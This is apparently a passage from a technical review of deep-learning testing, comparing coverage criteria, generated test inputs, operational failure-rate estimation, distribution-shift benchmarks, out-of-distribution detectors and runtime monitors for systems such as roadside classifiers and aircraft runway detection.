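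These experiments suggest that coverage measures how much a network's internal responses vary across a set of tests. This can help a tester avoid running thousands of nearly identical tests. But an answer can be right or wrong whether or not the internal response is unusual.

### Adversarial examples as a stand-in for faults

Most of these experiments count adversarial examples as the faults that good tests should find. Adversarial examples are easy to produce in large numbers, and their correct labels are known because they are the same as the original inputs' labels. They are also the right faults to count if the concern is a deliberate attack.

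For other purposes, adversarial examples are a narrow substitute for faults. Kim and colleagues point out that developers also count coding mistakes and badly chosen settings as faults, and that networks get ordinary inputs wrong without anyone attacking them. An attack that changes each pixel by 3% would not produce an image of a white lorry against a bright sky. A coverage criterion could therefore do badly in these experiments and still be good at finding the failures that matter on a road.

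The evidence on other kinds of failure is limited, but it doesn't favour coverage. Chen, Yan and colleagues also made sets of only ordinary inputs, and compared each set's coverage with the share of its inputs the network got wrong. None of the 61 correlations reached 0.4, and 45 were not statistically significant. This was a weak test, because random sets of 1,000 inputs have similar error rates. A network with 98.7% accuracy would get about 13 wrong in each, plus or minus four.

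*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of sets of tests with the number of faults they revealed, in 210 combinations of network, dataset, coverage criterion and number of inputs. Significant positive correlations were rare, and no criterion showed them consistently. The review by Guo and colleagues describes a study that found only weak correlations between coverage and fairness.

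Kim and colleagues recommend judging coverage criteria by real faults that developers have encountered, or by seeded faults until a good collection of real ones exists. The lack of realistic faults, which makes debugging tools hard to evaluate, is therefore an obstacle here too. Kim and colleagues also suggest building each set of tests by adding to the previous one, so that it is clear which set is stronger.

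## Do failures on artificial inputs predict failures in use?

Suppose a fuzzer finds 500 altered photographs that the roadside classifier gets wrong. The count depends on how long the fuzzer ran and which changes it tried, so the city can't use it to estimate how often the classifier will be wrong on the street. Nor can the city estimate this from the images that an adversarial attack produces.

Software engineers distinguish debug testing, which looks for any input that causes a failure, from operational testing, which estimates how often a system will fail in a particular setting. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, give the usual reasons for debug testing: a program should be correct in every setting, engineers seldom know exactly how people will use it, and some systems must be so reliable that even rare bugs matter. They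 argue that these reasons don't apply to neural networks, because developers expect a network to get some inputs wrong and a single wrong answer rarely shows how to correct it. The argument is weakest for systems that must be very reliable, because a rare failure in a network that triggers a car's brakes is just as dangerous as one in ordinary software.

### Tests without a right answer

A failure on a generated image is evidence against a network only if the image has a correct label. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the labels in use. The input doesn't have to look realistic, so a crudely edited photograph of a dog is valid if people can still recognize the dog.

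Distribution-aware testing tries to remove invalid tests automatically by discarding those unlike the training data. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) used a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. A VAE trained on the classifier's own training data usually rebuilds familiar images better than unfamiliar ones. For handwritten digits, they scored real digits and pictures of clothing with the VAE and chose the threshold that best separated the two.

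They applied this filter to tests from DeepXplore and two other generators, and it rejected 42% on average. It rejected more than 90% of the tests that DeepXplore made by covering part of a digit with a patch, but less than 1% of those made by altering small squares. The filter rejected every test from DeepConcolic, a generator that adapts a program-analysis technique to neural networks.

Invalid tests can also make a test set look more thorough. For one small digit network, 100 valid tests from DeepXplore reached 69% neuron coverage, and adding 100 invalid ones raised this to 81%.

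Dola and colleagues then built the filter into DeepXplore's search, which now tried to increase

(DeepXplore's original aim) + λ × (the VAE's score for the image).

Starting from 200 images for each of four digit networks, the new version found 191 valid tests in total and the original found 36. However, the VAE that guided the search also determined which tests counted as valid.

Berend (2021), in *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing*, used a detector trained with outlier exposure as a filter in a fuzzer, rejecting any input more unusual than 99% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, the filter reduced the number of failing tests from 24,646 to 10,983 when neuron coverage guided the fuzzer, but only from 3,656 to 3,299 with k-multisection coverage. Networks retrained on failures that passed the filter were 10.05% more accurate than networks retrained on randomly chosen failures. Berend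 measured accuracy on other generated failures, so this result doesn't show that the networks would do better in use.

### How far to trust the filter

The number of tests judged invalid depends heavily on the filter. Dola and colleagues repeated their check with another generative model, PixelCNN++. It rejected all the tests for the four digit networks from DLFuzz, which adds faint noise to images. The VAE had rejected 36% to 46% of these tests for three of the networks and less than 1% for the fourth. They avoided CIFAR-10 because generative models trained on it often fail to flag house numbers as unfamiliar.

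Riccio and Tonella compared two filters with human judgement by asking 220 people to label tests from five generators, with two people for each image. On average, the filters accepted 84% of the tests and agreed with people 78% of the time, but they did much worse on some tests. DeepXplore, one of the generators, often changed the black background of a handwritten digit, which rarely stops a person from reading it. On 93 such images, the filter based on the method of Dola and colleagues agreed with people only ten times. It rejected 65 digits that people could read and accepted all 18 that they couldn't.

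On ImageNet, both filters were too lenient. People agreed about ten of the images from the generator SinVAD and judged that four of them showed no real object, but the filters accepted all ten. The filters' VAEs had learned so many small visual details from ImageNet that they could reconstruct almost any image.

A valid test can have a different right answer from the one the tester assumes. SinVAD altered images of house numbers that showed a five. People could read 90% of the altered images, but only 9% of the readable ones still showed a five. Many of the reported failures may therefore have been correct answers.

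Newer generators have the same problem. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, compared three kinds of generative model and had 364 people check the results. For each task below, the figures are for the kind that produced the most usable tests when the search made large changes:

| Task | Reported failures | Valid | Valid, with the expected label |
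|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96 | 67 | 42 |
| House numbers | 83 | 30 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 73 | 73 | 63 |

The raw count for house numbers overstated the failures more than fivefold. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), keeping the generator closer to typical images raised the share of handwritten digits that people accepted from 44% to 80%, although there were only two assessors and the 44% comes from 25 images. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) keeps people involved and trains the filter on their labels.

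Even a filter that recognised unfamiliar images perfectly would discard some useful tests. If the training data contain no overturned lorries, the filter will reject a photograph of one, even though anyone could label it. Dola and colleagues suggest also putting an OOD detector in front of the network when it is in use. Testers would then check the network only on inputs the detector accepts, and check the detector on a much wider range.

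Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, object that such filters only separate outliers from everything else. Two images can both pass when one is a thousand times more common than the other. They propose weighting robustness by how likely each kind of input is:

R = Σ p(region) × r(region).

A region is a small neighbourhood of similar images, p is the chance that an input falls in it, and r is the share of inputs there that the network gets right. In a simplified example, 95% of photographs are in regions where r is 0.99 and 5% are in regions where it is 0.40. The robustness R, which is the average of r weighted by p, is then 0.96, whereas weighting the two groups equally would give about 0.70. Calculating R exactly for a real network would take far too much computation, so it is estimated from a sample.

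### Estimating the failure rate in use

Operational testing avoids invalid images by using real ones. The tester collects inputs from where the system will work, labels some of them and counts the failures. The inputs are often easy to collect but may be hard to label. Li, Cao and colleagues give the example of a hospital that wants to know how well a purchased network reads its own patients' scans. The hospital may need a biopsy to confirm a single label.

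Suppose the city labels n randomly chosen street photographs and the classifier gets them all right. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is

p ≈ 3 / n.

With 300 photographs and no failures, the city can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. With 10,000, the bound is 0.03%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the city would need three million labelled photographs without a failure. One failure among the three million would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

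Some systems need to fail less often than that, because a car that processes ten photographs a second would reach a million in 28 hours of driving. Smaller tests give little information about such rates. A network that fails once in a million photographs has a 99% chance of getting 10,000 right in a row, but one that fails a hundred times as often still has a 37% chance.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same source. A hundred successive video frames of one bus provide little more evidence than a single photograph. Earlier trials no longer come from the same source as new ones once the developer retrains the network or winter changes how the street looks.

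Testers can reduce the labelling by choosing inputs carefully. One method groups them by the network's confidence and spends more labels on the groups where accuracy is least certain. Li, Cao and colleagues put the most confident 80% of inputs in one group, the next 10% in another and the least confident 10% in a third. These groups received 20%, 40% and 40% of the labels. The tester measures accuracy in each group and averages the results according to the groups' sizes. The variance of the estimate, which measures how much it would differ from one sample to another, is

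Σ Pⱼ² × aⱼ(1 − aⱼ) / nⱼ,

where Pⱼ is a group's share of the inputs, aⱼ its accuracy and nⱼ its number of labels.

If the groups' accuracies are 99.9%, 95% and 70%, the variance of the estimate is 28% of that from a simple random sample with the same number of labels, so the tester could reach the same precision with 28% as many labels. But if the network's confidence doesn't help predict its accuracy, and all three groups are equally accurate, the variance is 3.25 times that of a random sample, because the estimate for 80% of the inputs relies on only 20% of the labels.

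In experiments on handwritten digits, the variance of the method's estimates was 20% to 38% of that from random sampling for three properly trained networks. For three networks trained on data in which two digits had swapped labels, it was 2.9 to 3.8 times that from random sampling. The method therefore works worst when the network has an undiscovered problem, which is when the city most needs a reliable estimate.

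Li, Cao and colleagues recommend using the outputs of the last hidden layer, just before the final answer, instead of confidence. Their method starts with a sample of 30 random inputs and adds five at a time. At each step it tries 300 random groups of five and keeps the one that makes the sample's neuron outputs most like those of the full collection. It tries to reproduce each neuron's range of outputs in the right proportions, whereas a coverage criterion would favour unusual activity. Across 20 experiments, it needed on average about half as many labels as random sampling, and it also worked for the networks trained on swapped labels.

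Halving the number of labels helps a hospital that needs to know whether accuracy is 93% or 96%. It makes little difference to a claim of one failure in a million, since collecting half of three million labels is still impractical. The reduction was also smaller, about 30%, for the most accurate digit network, which classified nearly 99% of images correctly.

### Changes that nobody designed

A developer can't take random samples from conditions that haven't occurred yet, such as next winter's weather or a new camera model, so researchers use several kinds of dataset to estimate how a network will perform. Corruption benchmarks alter existing photographs. The best known, ImageNet-C, adds noise, blur, simulated weather and digital artefacts to ImageNet test images at five strengths. Re-collected test sets contain new, unaltered photographs. ImageNetV2 is an attempt to reproduce the original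 ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet shows familiar objects in a variety of scenes. Other datasets cover changes in conditions within a particular field. ACDC, for example, contains street scenes photographed at night and in fog, rain and snow.

More accurate networks tend to do better on all of these, so a fair comparison has to allow for ordinary accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined a network's effective robustness as

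ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁).

Here acc₁ is the network's accuracy on the ordinary test set, acc₂ is its accuracy under the shift, and β(acc₁) is the acc₂ expected of a standard network with the same acc₁. If standard networks that score 98% on daytime photographs usually score 90% at dusk, a network that scores 98% in daytime and 93% at dusk has an effective robustness of three percentage points.

One study tested 204 ImageNet networks. Among standard networks, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Among the others, which included networks trained to resist attacks or corruptions, effective robustness (accuracy beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts) on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. A developer who chose a network for its resistance to attacks would therefore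 have learned almost nothing about how it would handle new photographs.

Adversarially trained networks were an exception on neighbouring video frames, where their answers were more consistent than their ordinary accuracy would predict, by an average of 6.7 points on one dataset. But with one common network design, they were still 8.5 points less accurate on that dataset than networks without such training. Some adversarially trained networks also did better than expected on paintings and sculptures of familiar objects. Training on much larger and more varied data was the only measure that helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small. At best, it reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

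Later studies mostly agreed. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) found that errors on corrupted and attacked images correlated with errors under natural shift, but added no significant information once ordinary error was known. Errors on other naturally shifted datasets were better predictors. For data in tables, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) found a correlation of 0.81 between ordinary and shifted accuracy. Methods meant to improve robustness narrowed the gap between the two mainly by lowering ordinary accuracy.

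In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks that resist attacks on familiar data also resist them under natural shifts. Across 706 networks, they found an almost perfectly linear relation between adversarial robustness on familiar data and on shifted data. A developer can therefore learn something about a network's resistance to attacks in fog by testing it against attacks in clear weather, but this doesn't show that resisting attacks helps a network recognise an unaltered bus in fog.

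### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has compared artificial changes with the real conditions they imitate. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared scores on artificially altered photographs with scores on ACDC's real bad weather and darkness:

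| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 changes | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial changes are a reliable stand-in for real ones overall, which seems to contradict the 2020 result. But they correlated the raw scores without adjusting for accuracy on unaltered inputs, so some of the agreement probably arises because better networks do better in all conditions. The comparison can help a city choose among networks, but it is weaker evidence that training against artificial corruptions would help on real roads.

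The fog result also matters for DeepTest, because artificial fog caused most of the failures it reported in steering networks. DeepTest used different filters and networks, but if its fog is no more realistic, those failures poorly predict which network would steer best in real fog.

The strength of a change matters too, so a test in light fog may not show which network will work best in heavy fog. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) found that one network's advantage over another can disappear when a change becomes only slightly stronger. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on gradually increasing changes such as snow, found that the ranking of networks sometimes differs from one strength to another.

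A good score on an old benchmark may also just reflect what a network saw in training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that web image collections contain many blurred, noisy and heavily compressed photographs, so most of ImageNet-C is no longer new to networks trained on them. Their benchmark uses six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. Accuracy was much lower than on ImageNet-C and varied more between networks, although the best networks matched or beat the best of 19 human participants. The distortions test whether a network can cope with something new, but they are deliberately unlike anything a roadside camera would record.

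Adversarial training may still help with natural shifts. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) finds that adversarial perturbations can improve robustness to shifts under specific conditions, although earlier work described a trade-off between adversarial robustness and robustness to shifts. A developer would need to test for this benefit on data from the intended setting.

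### When rare and hostile inputs matter most

Supporters of adversarial and debug testing can reply that a failure rate counts every failure equally. Suppose a classifier mislabels a van in one photograph in 50 and misses a pedestrian in one in a million. Its failure rate is about 2%, almost all of it from vans. If the classifier controls a car's brakes, missing a pedestrian matters far more, but a random sample of practical size would probably contain no missed pedestrians. The 3/n bound therefore strengthens the case for searching for failures, because random sampling is least informative about the failures that need to be rarest.

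Attackers don't choose inputs according to how often they occur naturally. A malicious file that fools a malware detector may be one in a billion today and very common next week. Taori and colleagues warn against using their results as a reason to stop studying adversarial examples, which they regard as a real security problem. Riccio and Tonella consider small pixel changes more relevant to security testing than to testing whether a system does its ordinary job.

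The right evidence therefore depends on the use. A city that counts traffic mainly needs a labelled random sample from its own cameras, and a new one when the seasons or cameras change. A hospital needs the same from its own patients, and can label fewer scans by choosing them carefully. For a malware detector, performance under strong attacks is better evidence than accuracy on ordinary files, and a certificate is useful if it covers changes that an attacker could make.

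The developer of a car's vision network needs both to search for dangerous failures and to estimate how often they would occur. Suppose a search shows that the network misses 40% of white lorries against a bright sky, and such scenes make up one in 10,000 photographs from the road. The network would then miss such a lorry about once in 25,000 photographs. The developer can estimate how common the scenes are without collecting millions of labelled failures. But if the 40% comes from generated images, the developer still has to check it against real photographs of such scenes.

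## Is an unfamiliar input the same as a wrong answer?

An OOD detector flags inputs that are unlike the training data, but people who rely on a system mostly want to know when its answer is wrong. The roadside classifier might correctly label a bus in light mist, even though none of its training photographs show mist like that. It also mislabels half the motorcycles on clear days, even though it trained on photographs of motorcycles in clear weather. A perfect OOD detector would reject the bus and accept all the motorcycles, including the mislabelled ones.

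### Model scope

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, distinguish the two aims formally. Let f(x) be the network's answer to an input x, and Ω(x) the right answer. The model scope is the set of inputs on which the network is right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

A perfect error detector would accept every input in D_f, the set of inputs the network gets right, and reject all others. A perfect OOD detector would accept every input in D_ID, the set of inputs that come from the training distribution, and reject all others. D_f depends on the network and changes when the developer retrains it, whereas D_ID depends only on the data.

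It is also unclear where D_ID ends. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test photographs in steps and measured a network's accuracy at each one:

| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (unaltered) | 0.937 |
| 2 | 0.804 |
| 3 | 0.552 |
| 4 | 0.379 |

These figures show no clear point at which the photographs become unfamiliar. Suppose a researcher counts factor 3 as unfamiliar and gives a perfect OOD detector 10,000 unaltered photographs and 10,000 brightened at factor 3. The detector rejects all the brightened photographs, of which the network gets 4,480 wrong and 5,520 right. It accepts all the unaltered ones, including 630 that the network gets wrong. It therefore catches 88% of the errors, but more than half of its rejections discard a right answer. At factor 2, it would catch 76% of the errors, and four in five rejections would discard a right answer.

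Guérin and colleagues consider a clearer definition, under which a set of images is unfamiliar if the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. That could help a city notice that its classifier is getting worse over the winter. But the definition applies only to sets of images, so the city can't use it to decide whether to reject a single photograph.

### What a perfect detector would miss

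To find out how much the difference between an unfamiliar input and a wrong answer matters, Guérin and colleagues paired each of three familiar datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and pictures of house numbers) with nine unfamiliar ones. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained familiar images that were brighter, blurred or pixelated, and three contained adversarial examples. They used two networks for each pairing, which made 54 scenarios. Because they knew which dataset each image came from, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector.

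In the scenarios with new classes, the simulated detector's median recall (the share of the network's errors it caught) was below 0.93. So in most of these scenarios, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors, even though it made no mistakes in detecting unfamiliar inputs. Recall was even lower for altered appearance and adversarial examples, where the detector also rejected many correct answers.

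The 7% would be much higher if new classes were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 roadside photographs show bicycles, and the classifier is right on 98% of the other 9,900. It makes 100 errors on bicycles and 198 on familiar vehicles, so a perfect OOD detector would catch only about a third of the 298 errors.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors in all 54 scenarios by how well they detected unfamiliar inputs and how well they detected errors. The two rankings differed. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which rejects an input if its neuron outputs fall outside the ranges found in training, had the highest recall for errors but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar inputs. A developer who chose a monitor from an OOD benchmark could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, a 2026 paper, cites several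 other studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection did worse at detecting failures.

An easy way to improve a monitor is to fit it only to examples that the network classifies correctly. Developers usually fit it to all the training examples, but one of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000. Leaving such examples out raised the average recall of Outside-the-Box from 0.75 to 0.77, with almost no loss of precision (the share of its rejections that were errors).

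### What the scores measure

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that detectors address the wrong question because their scores don't measure how likely an input is to have come from a different distribution. Last-layer scores reflect how unsure the network is about which label to give, and distance scores reflect how unusual its neuron outputs are.

A network trained on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks told them apart with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. A network can separate cats from airplanes and trucks without learning how cats differ from dogs, and this one's neuron outputs for the two animals almost entirely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

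Li, Lu and colleagues also gave four networks trained on ImageNet the same test as DINOv2. They trained a linear classifier on the networks' neuron outputs for both familiar and unfamiliar images, and it still couldn't clearly separate the two on the harder datasets. They treat the remaining error as a limit for any method that uses those outputs, but a more flexible classifier might do somewhat better.

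Useful differences can also get lost among irrelevant ones. The researchers reduced the neuron outputs to between 32 and 256 combinations, choosing the number that best detected each unfamiliar dataset. This improved the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the combinations that helped with one dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them without knowing which unfamiliar inputs the system will receive.

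A network can be uncertain about the label of a familiar image and confident about an unfamiliar one. For example, a photograph of a car beside a bus may leave it uncertain which label to choose, although both objects are familiar. When the familiar images were ImageNet photographs with several acceptable labels, uncertainty scores separated them from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. On pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of ImageNet's classes, the networks were as confident as on familiar images, and detection was close to chance.

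Li, Lu and colleagues examined several proposed remedies:

- Combining distance and uncertainty helped with some networks and datasets but not consistently.
- Bayesian methods estimate how unsure the network is about its own weights. This uncertainty shrinks as the training data grow, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible.
- An extra "anything else" class worked only when the examples used to train it resembled what came later. A network that learned to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice.

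A simple example from the same paper helps to explain why a better model of the training data isn't always a better detector. Familiar readings follow a normal curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar readings gives 2 and −2 the same density. But the ratio that matters is

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar) = exp(2x − 2),

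which is 7.4 at x = 2 and 0.002 at x = −2. Ranking readings by the ratio gives an AUROC of 0.92, while ranking them by the perfect model's density gives 0.86. Calculating the ratio requires knowing something about the unfamiliar readings.

Many existing detectors still do far better than chance, but these results suggest that better scores computed from the same network will bring limited gains.

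### Separating new classes from changes of appearance

A detector can also do well on a benchmark by reacting to an irrelevant difference. If all the familiar images are sharp daytime photographs and all the unfamiliar ones are grainy, the detector can tell them apart without recognising anything they show.

To prevent this, *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) introduced the kind of test later used in OpenOOD v1.5, adding images of familiar classes with a changed appearance that detectors should accept. For a network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, these were house numbers and digits from another collection. The unfamiliar images included letters in a style similar to MNIST. Adding the changed digits to the test lowered the AUROC of maximum softmax probability for detecting the letters from 0.89 to 0.33, which means the detector usually rated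 a letter as more familiar than a digit.

The same thing happened with a network trained to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one Spanish region. When chest X-rays from other sources counted as familiar, maximum softmax probability had an average AUROC of 0.22 for detecting bone X-rays and CT scans. A hospital using this detector would have flagged many ordinary chest X-rays to doctors and accepted images of hands.

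Yang, Zhou and Liu also built a score from nothing but the averages and spreads of the first layer's outputs, which mostly reflect an image's style. On the old digit benchmark it achieved an average AUROC above 0.99, so a detector could solve that benchmark without any information about which digits it was looking at. Their proposed remedy, SEM, subtracts this style score from one based on the last layers:

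SEM(x) = log p(all features) − log p(style features).

SEM raised the AUROC for the letters to 0.97. It did less well on very different images, such as photographs of scenes, where style is a helpful clue.

Full-spectrum evaluation has its own weakness as a test of safety because it treats every house number as an input to accept, even if a network trained on MNIST misreads it. A monitor that rejected the misread numbers would get a lower score, even though its users need it to reject them.

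Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, instead collected images of new classes while changing appearance as little as possible. They started with the larger collection from which ImageNet's 1,000 classes come, then removed broader and narrower versions of those classes, such as "frozen dessert" when "ice cream" is familiar, and classes that people can't reliably tell apart, such as violas and violins. This left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

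They tested nine scores on 13 networks. The table gives average AUROCs for five of the scores. OpenImage-O is an older set of new classes from a different source, and the last column counts misclassified ImageNet photographs as well as new classes as errors to detect:

| Score | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | All errors, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.869 |
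| Highest last-layer value | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.841 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.831 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.810 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.659 |

ASH beat maximum softmax probability, the 2016 baseline, by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, but this lead disappeared on ImageNet-OOD. None of the nine scores beat the baseline by as much as one point on ImageNet-OOD, and none beat it at detecting errors.

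The highest last-layer value was slightly better than the baseline at detecting new classes but worse at detecting errors, even though every image of a new class is also an error. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that it ranked the new classes almost exactly as the baseline did. Its advantage came from scoring misclassified ImageNet photographs as more familiar, which counts as an improvement in OOD detection but makes the network's mistakes harder to catch.

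Harmless changes to an image also shifted the newer scores sharply. After the researchers zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the network still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence. One recent score rated the original more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images, but the zoomed version more familiar than only 62%. Several detectors flagged blurred photographs and accepted noisy ones even on networks with random weights, for which no image is familiar. On those networks, their detection of ImageNet-OOD images was close to chance, as it should be.

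### The reply for OOD detection

Flagging unfamiliar inputs also catches wrong answers when the input belongs to a new class. If a classifier has no bicycle class, any label it gives a bicycle is wrong, so a detector that flags the bicycle can't be discarding a right answer. Developers also need to find such inputs to collect examples and add the missing class.

A further defence is that nobody can observe model scope during use. If a network has only two labels, a perfect error detector would turn it into a perfect classifier, because the system could switch the label whenever the detector raised an alarm. Detecting every error is therefore as hard as the original task. Model scope is a good standard for judging a monitor afterwards, but a developer has to build the monitor from signals available during use, and unfamiliarity is one of them.

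Rejecting some unfamiliar inputs can also be reasonable even when the network would get them right. The roadside classifier was tested only in daytime, so the city has no good reason to rely on its label for a bus at midnight, even if that label turns out to be correct.

Detectors can also track gradual changes that no single input reveals. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of plants growing slowly around a farm robot, along with an example of sudden change, a lighting failure in a warehouse, which a robot should notice at once. An alarm about such a shift can prompt developers to retrain the network and the detector, and to revise the safety case for the whole system.

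Guérin and colleagues recommend keeping unfamiliar inputs in the tests but scoring monitors by the errors they catch. They don't propose abandoning the existing methods. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) likewise argues for judging a system on familiar and unfamiliar inputs together. Few evaluations do this yet.

### Choosing a threshold without examples of danger

A monitor has to accept or reject each input, whatever it is meant to detect, so it needs a threshold. A good AUROC only means that a good threshold exists. In tests on reinforcement learning, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) found that some detectors separated normal and abnormal situations well but were slow to cross their alarm threshold.

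Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, compared four sets of images for choosing a monitor's threshold: familiar images alone, familiar images plus the threat the monitor would later face, familiar images plus eight other threats, and all of these. The threats were new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks like those in the earlier study. Pairing each of 24 monitors with each of nine threats gave 216 cases per set. The researchers judged the monitors by the network errors they caught. The networks got some familiar images wrong, so those images alone were of some use in choosing the threshold.

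They first chose thresholds by F1, a common score that combines precision and recall, but in 116 of 864 trials the resulting monitor rejected everything. This can happen when most of the tuning images are errors. If 90% are, rejecting all of them gives a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, for an excellent F1 of 0.95. They therefore also tried correcting the imbalance before calculating F1, and using a different measure:

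g-mean = √(share of errors rejected × share of right answers accepted).

A monitor that rejects everything scores zero on this measure.

Thresholds worked best when the tuning images included the actual threat. When they didn't, it was better to tune on familiar images alone, because adding the other threats did not improve F1 and made the g-mean worse. The other threats were so varied that they spread out the scores of both right and wrong answers, and the best threshold for the mixture did not work well for any one of them. The usual rule of accepting 95% of right answers gave a worse balance than choosing the threshold by g-mean, although it caused fewer false alarms.

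Examples of unfamiliar data can also be a poor guide for tuning the detector. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) found that a detector's performance could vary greatly with the unfamiliar dataset used to tune it, and proposed a tuning method that needs only the network's training data.

Even the familiar images used to calibrate a detector have to be representative of those it will process in use. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), detectors calibrated on training data produced 1.94 times the intended rate of false alarms, because the familiar images in the test differed slightly from those in training. At that ratio, a city that planned for 5% false alarms would get nearly 10%. Letting the detector update itself during use is also risky. If it wrongly adds a familiar image to its stored examples of unfamiliar ones,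 it becomes more likely to make the same mistake again. Some detectors that updated without a safeguard performed worse than if they had never updated.

### Monitors for landing aircraft

Two studies from 2026 apply these ideas to software that finds a runway in images from an approaching aircraft. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, combined three monitors:

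- An operating-domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and angle against the limits for a normal approach.
- An OOD monitor checks whether an image's brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values and number of edges are within the range of the training images.
- A model-scope monitor checks whether the network's last-layer values resemble those from correct detections in training.

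The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. An answer counted as right only if the network's box closely matched the true outline of the runway, and by this strict standard the network failed on 20.2% of images. The table converts the reported rates into shares:

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
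| Operating domain | 20.5% | 23% | 22% |
| OOD | 19.1% | 20% | 21% |
| Model scope | 10.6% | 20% | 38% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 24% |

The network was wrong on about 20% of the images the OOD monitor rejected, which is hardly better than rejecting images at random. The model-scope monitor caught about as many errors with roughly half as many rejections. Each monitor caught mostly different errors, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement one another. But together the three rejected correct answers on 31.1% of all images, and the network was still wrong on nearly 18% of the images they accepted. The researchers conclude that the loss of availability is too great for safety-critical systems.

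The results were very different on corrupted images. With the strongest noise, the network failed on 82% of images. The OOD monitor caught all of these errors, while the model-scope monitor caught only 6%, perhaps because the noise also disrupted the values that monitor relies on. However, the OOD monitor also rejected almost every image with the lightest noise, although the network was right on 68% of them. It missed most errors under a moderate frosted-glass blur, which apparently changed its four measurements too little. A very simple OOD monitor can therefore be valuable when a camera fails badly, even if it is nearly useless on an ordinary approach.

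Guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, calls for monitoring a network's inputs, outputs and internal representation of the situation. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a way to monitor outputs by checking whether the predicted points are consistent with one another, and tests it on predictions deliberately shifted by 184 metres.

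In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) monitored a network's internal representation by breaking down its neuron outputs into 512 recurring patterns. They classed patterns as content, such as runway edges, if they appeared about equally often in images from two simulators and two satellite services, and the rest as style. The monitor accepted an image if enough of the right patterns were present. Using only 34 patterns, 78% of which were content, it had an AUROC of 0.96.

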